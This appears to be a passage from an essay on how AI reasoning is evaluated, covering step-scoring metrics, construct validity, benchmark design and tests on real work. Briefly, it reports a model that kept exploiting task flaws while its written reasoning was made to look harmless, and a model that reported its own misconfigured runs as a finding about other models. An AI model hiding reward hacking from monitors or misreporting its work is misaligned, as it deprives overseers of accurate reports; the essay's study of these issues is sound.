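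If a model's score doesn't fall when the numbers in a problem are changed, that is good evidence that the model isn't recalling particular answers. But a model that has practised thousands of problems about prices and tips may have a routine that works for any numbers. Only adding an irrelevant fact or a new rule would reveal that the model doesn't check whether the routine applies.

### Scoring the written steps

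If answers reveal so little about how a model reached them, evaluators could score the working as well, as teachers do. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, make the case for this. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Reasoning is a kind of search. The solver chooses each step in light of the previous ones and stops when it reaches the goal, so the number of steps depends on the problem.
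2. A language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. In a single pass, it therefore can't carry out a search of unlimited length.
3. By writing down intermediate results and reading them again, it can continue for as long as the problem requires.
4. The final answer doesn't show whether such a search took place, since recall and learned associations can give the same answer. Evaluators should therefore examine the written steps.

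Evaluators can measure whether the reasoning steps a model gives are valid and faithful. Steps are valid if each is correct and they are consistent with one another and with the conclusion. They are faithful if they reflect the information the model relied on to reach its answer.

A right answer can come from invalid steps. Suppose a model writes, for Lee's lawns, that 33 × 16 = 518, that 3 × 10 = 40, and that 518 + 40 = 558. Two of the three steps are wrong, but the errors cancel out. To measure validity, Nwadike and colleagues propose a step validity rate (SVR) and a verified solution rate (VSR):

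SVR = (1/N) Σⱼ (1/Tⱼ) Σₜ vⱼₜ

VSR = (1/N) Σⱼ Πₜ vⱼₜ

Here N is the number of problems, Tⱼ is the number of steps in the solution to problem j, and vⱼₜ is 1 if step t is valid and 0 if it isn't. If a model solves two problems, one with only valid steps and the other with the steps above, its answer accuracy is 100%. Its SVR is (1 + 1/3) / 2, or 67%. Its VSR is 50%, because one invalid step disqualifies a solution.

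To test faithfulness, an evaluator changes a step and checks whether the answer changes accordingly. In a correct solution to Lee's problem, the evaluator could replace 528 with 628 and let the model continue. If the model relies on that step, it should answer 658. The intervention faithfulness rate is the share of such changes that have the expected effect.

The test can also penalise a model for being careful. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) describes how Gemini 3 Flash noticed an error planted in its working, corrected it and gave the right answer. Because the answer didn't change, the test would count the step as one the model hadn't relied on, although the model had evidently read it closely. Evaluators therefore need to read what the model writes after the planted error as well as its answer. Even that may not be enough, since a Mistral model in the same study said it would correct any mistakes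 but never said what the mistake was.

The argument for scoring steps is strongest for long problems, because the limit on a single pass applies to problems that can grow without bound, such as proofs of any depth. A syllogism or a short number series needs only a few steps, which a model with dozens of layers may be able to complete without writing anything. Nwadike and colleagues accept that reasoning can be internal, and give the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who could still reason after losing the ability to speak, though others needed a device to follow his reasoning. They prefer written steps because outsiders can check them, while companies rarely give access to the inside of their models.

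### When the written steps aren't the reasoning

The main difficulty is that the reasoning a model writes down may not be how it reached its answer. Nwadike and colleagues discuss earlier experiments in which the answer often stayed the same after researchers shortened a model's reasoning or inserted mistakes. They reply that faithfulness is a matter of degree, and that researchers should measure and improve it rather than give up on written steps. That is a reasonable research programme, but it means that we can learn little about how a model reasons from a high validity score until someone has also shown that its steps are faithful.

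*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that correct answers to school arithmetic problems often came with invalid written steps, and more often on harder problems. Nobody had pressured the models to hide anything. Either they did part of the work without writing it down, or they made errors that happened not to affect the answer.

The difficulty may grow as models improve. In November 2026, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that the ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. As pretraining improves, models can presumably solve more of the short problems in reasoning tests without writing, and their written steps on those problems become less informative. Longer problems should remain better suited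 to step scoring, because a model can work out only so much in sequence without writing.

Step scores could also become misleading if developers used them in training. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* cites an experiment in which researchers penalised a model for bad reasoning in its written steps. The model kept exploiting flaws in its tasks, but its steps now looked harmless. A penalty for invalid steps might likewise teach a model to write a textbook solution beside an answer it found another way. It seems safer to use step scores only for evaluation.

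### Evidence from inside a model

Researchers can study a model's internal workings instead of relying on what it writes. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2025) did this for syllogisms in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*. They looked for a circuit, a small set of a model's components that is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour.

In one type of item, the model must complete "all A are B, all B are C, therefore all A are" with C. To find the components responsible, the researchers ran the model on this text and on a version with different terms, then copied the activity of one component from one run into the other. If this changes the model's preference for C, the component probably helps to produce the answer.

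Researchers found a circuit that suppresses the middle term, B, which appears in both premises and is the tempting wrong answer. With B suppressed, the model passes C forward as the answer. The circuit works for different terms, so it doesn't depend on memorized sentences. But when the terms were real words, other components that carry knowledge of the world also influenced the answer. This may be how a content effect arises.

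Kim and colleagues conclude that the circuit works regardless of content and carries over to other syllogisms, but doesn't consist of abstract logical rules. It therefore fits neither recall nor logic in the full sense. The circuit was necessary and sufficient only for the forms of syllogism that the models got right at least 60% of the time. A rule like "suppress the term that appears twice" is a shortcut that happens to be correct for a whole class of arguments.

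The main analysis was of a version of GPT-2, a small 2019 model that completed the sentence without writing any steps. It shows that researchers can sometimes find out which of several possible processes produced an answer, but not how a current reasoning model solves a syllogism, let alone a long proof.

### Whether the process should count at all

Some researchers think a reasoning test shouldn't measure the process that produces an answer. Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind define abilities by what a system can accomplish, and Dhar and colleagues would measure only how well it performs across many tasks. A plan that reaches its goal is useful however the model found it. We also judge people mostly by results, since we can't see their reasoning either and their own accounts of it may be wrong. If only humanlike processes counted as reasoning, a system that solved every problem in a nonhuman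 way would count as unable to reason, which seems absurd.

Nwadike and colleagues would reply that final answers help too little in finding out why a model fails. That is a good reason for developers to study the process, but it doesn't show that the process is part of the ability. A doctor has to examine a patient's nerves and muscles to find out why the patient can't walk, but being able to walk still means being able to get from place to place.

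The two views are closer than they seem, because tests with altered items also score only answers. If we define the ability to solve Lee's problem as getting it right with any names, any numbers, irrelevant facts and new rules, then a model that has only memorized the answer, 558, lacks the ability, and we can say so without knowing how the model works inside. The process matters most where evaluators can't test the full range of cases. If they know that a model multiplies every number of lawns by the price, they can predict its mistake about the neighbour before anyone has written that problem, which they couldn't do from its past scores alone.

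## Whether narrow tasks can stand in for the broader capability

Hardly anyone needs a language model to solve syllogisms. Evaluators use them because they want to know how a model handles arguments in general, and perhaps whether it could do a job such as reviewing contracts. Suppose a model gets 192 of 200 syllogisms right, or 96%. Getting from that score to a claim about contracts takes four inferences, and each needs its own evidence:

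| Inference | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| From these 200 syllogisms to all syllogisms | A large, representative sample and no contamination |
| From syllogisms to deduction | Similar results on other deductive tasks, such as logic grids and long proofs |
| From deduction to reasoning in general | Signs that deduction shares something with induction and planning |
| From reasoning to performance in use | A match between test scores and results on real work |

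Freiesleben (2026) observes in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that researchers who test language models are familiar only with the statistical conditions for validity, which concern the inference from the test items to all items of the same kind. If the 200 syllogisms are a random sample, the model's true accuracy is probably between 92% and 98%. But if the evaluator used only ten of the 64 possible premise pairs, that range applies only to those ten. Evaluators can also compare two syllogism tests that different teams built independently. If both measure the same thing, models that do well on one should do well on the other.

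The inference from syllogisms to deduction can fail even if the score is perfectly accurate, because a model may have learned something like a table of 64 answers, which would not help it with a five-premise argument. The evidence for the inference from deduction to reasoning in general is incomplete, since the studies of a general factor left out planning. For the last inference, Freiesleben gives the example of using a reasoning score to choose a model for filling in tax forms, where the evaluator would have to show that the score correlates strongly with skill at tax forms.

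Small losses in correlation at each step can add up to a large one. Suppose that across many models, syllogism scores correlate at 0.8 with deduction, deduction correlates at 0.8 with reasoning, and reasoning correlates at 0.6 with the quality of contract reviews. If these are the only connections, syllogism scores correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6 ≈ 0.38 with the quality of contract reviews, and explain only about 15% of the variation in that quality between models.

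An evaluator can also directly compare models' syllogism scores with how well they review contracts. A strong correlation would be a good reason to use the test to choose a model. But it wouldn't show that the test measures reasoning, because both results might depend on something else, such as careful reading.

### Three accounts of validity

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a test score as a measure of what the test is meant to measure. Freiesleben compares three accounts of construct validity from psychology. Evaluators would check the same syllogism test differently depending on which account they followed.

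Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955 that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a network of expected relations, which they called a nomological network. A theory of deduction might predict that syllogism scores rise with scores on logic grids and with working memory, and have little to do with emotional intelligence. The evaluator gives all these tests to many models and compares the correlations with those predictions. Checking for the expected relations is called convergent analysis, and checking that supposedly unrelated abilities are unrelated is called discriminant analysis.

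Samuel Messick, in 1989, and later Michael Kane argued that each interpretation and use of a test score needs its own supporting argument, so a test isn't valid or invalid in itself. The syllogism test might be good enough for choosing a model to check whether short conclusions follow from short premises, but not for choosing one to plan trips. Messick also counted the consequences of using a score as part of validity, so it would matter to validity if a law firm relied on the test and missed faulty clauses.

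Denny Borsboom and colleagues proposed a simpler and more demanding standard in 2004. A test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. By this standard, the syllogism test measures deductive ability only if models have such an ability and those with more of it score higher because of it. Correlations with other tests can't establish this, but experiments on a model's internal workings might. One such experiment found a circuit in GPT-2 for one form of syllogism.

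The accounts can lead to different conclusions about the same model. If the model answers from a memorised table, Borsboom would say that its score doesn't measure deduction. Kane could still accept the score for a user who only needs short syllogisms solved. Cronbach and Meehl's method might not detect the problem, because a correlation across a hundred models hardly changes if one of them uses a table.

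### Freiesleben's case for the network and a reply

Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's account for language models. The causal account requires reasoning to exist inside a model, and it is unclear what that would mean. Research on the internal workings of models has mostly found mechanisms for narrow tasks and concepts, such as addition or the Golden Gate Bridge. Kane and Messick's account avoids this problem but gives little help in deciding what "reasoning" means. Kane accepted that inferences about theoretical constructs usually need a network to support them.

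The network approach is also more practical for language models than for people, because running another benchmark on the same models is easy, while giving the same people dozens of long tests is not. Freiesleben suggests starting from the CHC theory of human abilities, so that "reasoning" keeps roughly the meaning it has when we apply it to people. Researchers would then build a test for each task in the network, combine the tests into weighted scores and compare the correlations with the theory. If they conflict, researchers can't determine from the data alone whether the tests or the theory is wrong, but Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first.

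Borsboom replies that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". This objection is especially serious for language models because the models' size, shared origins and handling of answer formats can all produce correlations between tests. Freiesleben answers that a causal structure would produce systematic correlations, so a good fit with the network is at least necessary. Even that seems too strong, since saturated tests barely correlate with anything.

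Language models' scores on ordinary benchmarks tend to rise together, so a new reasoning test would probably pass a convergent analysis whatever it measured. The discriminant analysis would be hard to pass for the same reason.

The result also depends on how the researcher draws the network. Freiesleben expects reasoning to be unrelated to emotional intelligence, but Hendrycks and colleagues count theory of mind as part of reasoning. Freiesleben also places planning under reasoning in the CHC scheme, although Carroll's list of fluid reasoning abilities doesn't include it.

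A network is still a good way to make people say what they mean by reasoning, and Freiesleben accepts that the accounts can complement one another. But someone deciding whether to use a model will find an argument about that particular use more helpful than a complete theory of reasoning.

### How benchmark designers support their claims

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how well benchmark designers support such inferences. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published up to 2024, to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini screened these down to 522. Twenty-nine experts then selected 445 papers that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered 21 questions about each. Reasoning was among the most common subjects, at 18.5% of the benchmarks.

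| Feature | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Scores at least some answers by exact match | 81.3% |
| Uses statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Compares models with people | 32.4% |
| Compares results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Offers evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

Of the definitions, 47.8% were of contested concepts. In 27% of the benchmarks, the designers chose at least some items because they were readily available. This can bias a test in ways that are easy to overlook. For example, the AIME mathematics competition doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score is therefore a poor guide to how it handles larger numbers.

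Some figures in the table describe reasonable choices, such as using exact matching to mark a syllogism. The lack of statistical analysis is harder to excuse, because without it a reader can't tell whether a two-point lead reflects a real difference.

The reviewers' judgments are also somewhat uncertain. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement, corrected for chance, was .52, where 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that would mean agreeing about 76% of the time. The review also gives every new benchmark equal weight, so it is a better guide to how researchers design tests than to the tests companies use most.

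Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Designers should define the phenomenon they want to measure, say which aspects they leave out, and measure its components separately. They should control for other skills that affect the score, such as following an output format, and choose items that represent the phenomenon's whole range. Anyone reusing an old dataset should report its weaknesses and compare results on the old and new versions. Someone designing a syllogism test would therefore cover all 64 premise pairs and check separately that each model can answer in the required format. These steps would strengthen the first inference considerably, but they wouldn't show that syllogisms represent deduction.

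### Why evaluators keep using narrow tasks

Narrow tasks let evaluators change one thing at a time and measure the effect on accuracy. For example, they can change the names in a syllogism while keeping its form, or make a proof one step longer. Two contract reviews differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to isolate the cause of a difference in accuracy. Narrow tasks also have exact answers, so evaluators can run thousands of them without disputes over scoring.

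Narrow tasks can also help diagnose why a model fails at a broader one. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a research task in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models. Astra set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. It may have lacked knowledge of how much output the models needed, or it may have failed to look for other explanations of a surprising result. We can't determine which from one such mistake, but we could from a set of small tasks that hold the knowledge constant and vary the number of plausible explanations.

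Broad tasks can also make a model look less able than it is, because the chance of a mistake grows with the number of steps, even when each step is easy. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, call this amalgamation and warn that it leads evaluators to underestimate abilities. However, real jobs also have many steps, and an employer cares whether the whole job is done correctly.

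### Objections to narrow tasks

Hong and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that studies progress in AI, give several reasons why models do better on benchmarks than at work. Benchmark designers often pick tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the benchmarks. Benchmarks also tend to compare new models with older ones instead of with people.

Dhar and colleagues object to treating a set of puzzles as a measure of intelligence. They say evaluators who do this often make three assumptions, which they call generality, stability and realism. Generality is the aim of doing well across many kinds of task. Stability is the belief that a fixed set of tasks will keep representing what matters. Realism is the belief that a single hidden property produces success on the tasks. They think evaluators need only generality.

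They illustrate this with robots that have to play handball, badminton and polo. An engineer who believes in stability trains a robot only on handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. An engineer who believes in realism looks for a general "athletic intelligence", but no single set of internal values suits all three games. A third engineer trains for the whole range and succeeds. The example explains the position well but doesn't support it, because the researchers stipulate how each robot performs instead of testing whether practice at two games helps with a third.

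The evidence comes from comparing models' scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles with their results on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. Models that did better on the puzzles did not necessarily do better in the votes. This is a good reason not to choose a chatbot by its puzzle scores, but it is weak evidence about reasoning because voters may prefer an answer for its tone or layout.

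Their proposed measure of generality has a problem of its own. They plot a model's success rate ψ(h) against task difficulty h, calculate the spread

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh,

where h̄ is the average difficulty weighted by success, and define generality as 1/S. Suppose one model solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder, while another solves every task up to difficulty 10. S² is 1/12 for the weaker model and 1000/12 for the stronger one, so the weaker model counts as about 32 times as general. The measure rewards a model for failing only above a clear level of difficulty, which is useful for prediction, but it has to be read together with how high that level is.

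Another objection is that a model may get a narrow task right by relying on familiar patterns of words. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, accept that a model can succeed on a benchmark that lacks construct validity. So they designed tasks where those patterns usually lead to wrong answers. They described invented languages with rare or unknown combinations of features, gave no examples, and asked models to write in them or translate into them. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama, and Qwen with and without extended reasoning, running each rule 50 times per model.

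For every rule, at least one model clearly followed it, and for most rules, most models did. Some outputs matched a complex translation key exactly. Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that models do more than reproduce superficial patterns of words, contrary to the strong "stochastic parrot" view.

The researchers claim only that models can form some abstractions from the meaning of an instruction. A few clear successes are enough to support this, because a long, exact translation wouldn't be produced by luck. They don't claim that the models reason, or that they would follow such rules reliably. The models are old by late 2026, but their age hardly matters to a claim that something is possible. These tasks therefore show that a narrow test can support a firm conclusion if the conclusion is also narrow.

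### Forecasting success on new questions

If a narrow test measures an ability, its results should help predict how a model does on new questions. An average score predicts this poorly. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, for example, but that average gives the same forecast for the easiest problem as for the hardest.

Zhou and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) rated the questions as well as the models. They wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, each running from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question is and how much work it bundles together. In one of their examples, the task is to work out how the first of five classes relates to the last, given four premises that link them in a chain. This might rate 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for understanding other minds. They used a language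 model to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.

Fifteen models then answered the questions. A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because it is too weak on the second scale.

To make the forecasts, the researchers trained a separate program for each model to predict success from the 18 ratings and from how hard the answer was to guess. They scored the forecasts by AUROC, the chance that a question the model got right had received a higher forecast than one it got wrong. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for new tasks and 0.75 for new benchmarks.

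This is some of the best evidence that results on one set of questions can carry over to another. A Llama model trained to forecast from the questions' text did equally well on familiar tasks, but its forecasts were worse on new tasks and much worse on new benchmarks. The ratings presumably capture something about the questions that the wording alone doesn't.

However, the method needed ratings on several demands, including knowledge, though six of them were enough for comparable results. This is far from predicting everything else from a syllogism score. Zhou and colleagues also found that benchmarks often measure more than their designers say. For example, a set of civil service exam questions that supposedly tests logical reasoning also placed considerable demands on most of the other abilities.

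A model's knowledge depended mostly on its size, while extended reasoning improved logical and quantitative reasoning. Extended reasoning also improved the understanding of other minds, although only about 300 questions tested this. If the result holds, a network of abilities in which reasoning and social understanding are unrelated would not fit these models.

The forecasts were less reliable on new benchmarks, especially for reasoning models. Their AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for reasoning models and by 0.01 to 0.06 for other models. The researchers think the larger drop is partly because they had too few very hard questions, since the best models still solved many at level 5. The strongest of the 15 models was OpenAI's o1, so current models would need a harder set of questions.

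Nearly all the questions were also self-contained, and few required a model to act and respond to results. In the supplement to the *Nature* article, Zhou and colleagues note that no fixed benchmark can represent everything people do with a general-purpose model, and that real problems may differ in difficulty from test problems. So the study supports generalizing from one set of test questions to another, but provides little evidence about whether results generalize to real work.

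### Real work

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong and colleagues still count this as failure, because a person would have had to correct or reject every piece of work. The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones. When Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic from examples of Epoch's style, it produced a cluttered chart, while Epoch's designer made a simple one.

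Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, but Astra averaged 65% on the work tasks, 17 points below Fable. Their index scores therefore gave little indication of this difference.

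No model passed any task, partly because of how Epoch chose the tasks. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one attempt. A test that drops tasks once models can do them will always make models look some way from automating the work. The tasks also come from one organisation with its own standards.

A study by Mercor, a company that publishes its own AI benchmarks, had the opposite result. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) compared models with 12 junior accountants on four accounting tasks. The accountants averaged about 37%, while Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts and took less than ten minutes each time. But Mercor had simplified the tasks, and Barton describes them as well defined. Together with Epoch's results, this suggests that narrow tests best predict performance on work that resembles a narrow test.

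### Open problems in mathematics

Research mathematics is hard, but a program can check a fully formalised proof, just as it can check answers to a syllogism test. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a version for the proof checker Lean (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, October 2026). The result implies that for many optimisation problems, finding solutions even slightly better than the standard approximations is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computing. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

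This result is direct evidence that an AI system can find an original proof of a famous problem. The model can't have memorised the proof, because no proof existed. But one proof doesn't show how many other problems the system tried and failed to solve, so it doesn't establish how reliable the system is.

*Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics, yet the same model missed Epoch's standard on every task. Difficulty alone doesn't explain this contrast. A likely explanation is that a solver can check a proof along the way, while a good chart or research plan depends on judgments that are harder to state. Developers can also train models more easily on tasks with checkable answers.

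A model's strengths can vary even among checkable tasks. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports that Astra scores a record 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but 164 on its software index, behind Fable 5.1's 167. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes similar unevenness, calling Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI but still well behind people in important areas.

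### What a pass and a failure each show

How much a result tells us depends on how often models with and without the ability would get it. Bayes' rule, which gave the probability of a rule behind a number series, works here too. Suppose we think there is an even chance that a model has the ability in question, and compare a short syllogism test with an open mathematical problem, using invented figures:

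| | Syllogism test | Open problem |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing with the ability | 98% | 30% |
| Chance of passing without it | 30% | 0.1% |
| Probability of the ability after a pass | 77% | 99.7% |
| Probability of the ability after a failure | 3% | 41% |

Passing the syllogism test is only moderate evidence that a model can deduce reliably, because it can also pass by memory or a shortcut. Failing is strong evidence that it can't, since a model that deduces reliably should almost never fail. A proof of the open problem would be nearly conclusive evidence of this ability, but failing to find one is only weak evidence against it, because most able mathematicians would fail too.

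Evaluators can make a pass on the syllogism test more informative by using new or altered items. If these items reduce a model's chance of passing without the ability from 30% to 2%, a pass raises the probability that the model has the ability to 98%.

Failing a test is strong evidence that a model lacks an ability only if models with that ability would rarely fail. Some of Apple's river crossing puzzles had no solution, and changing two settings almost tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3. If unclear wording or a poor setup made able models fail the syllogism test 40% of the time, the probability that a model had the ability despite failing would be 36% instead of 3%.

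What a narrow task can show also depends on the claim being tested. One convincing success is enough to show that a model can sometimes deduce something new, and failures elsewhere don't refute that. The claim that a model reasons reliably covers every kind of reasoning, so repeated failure on one fair test refutes it, but success on that test doesn't show that the model is reliable at the other kinds. Failure at syllogisms doesn't show that a model can't reason at all, just as failure at Epoch's graphics doesn't show that Fable 5.2 can't do physics.

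A law firm that wants a model to review contracts could use syllogisms to rule out models, after checking that the failures aren't due to the wording or the answer format. To choose among the models that pass, the firm would have to test them on contracts.
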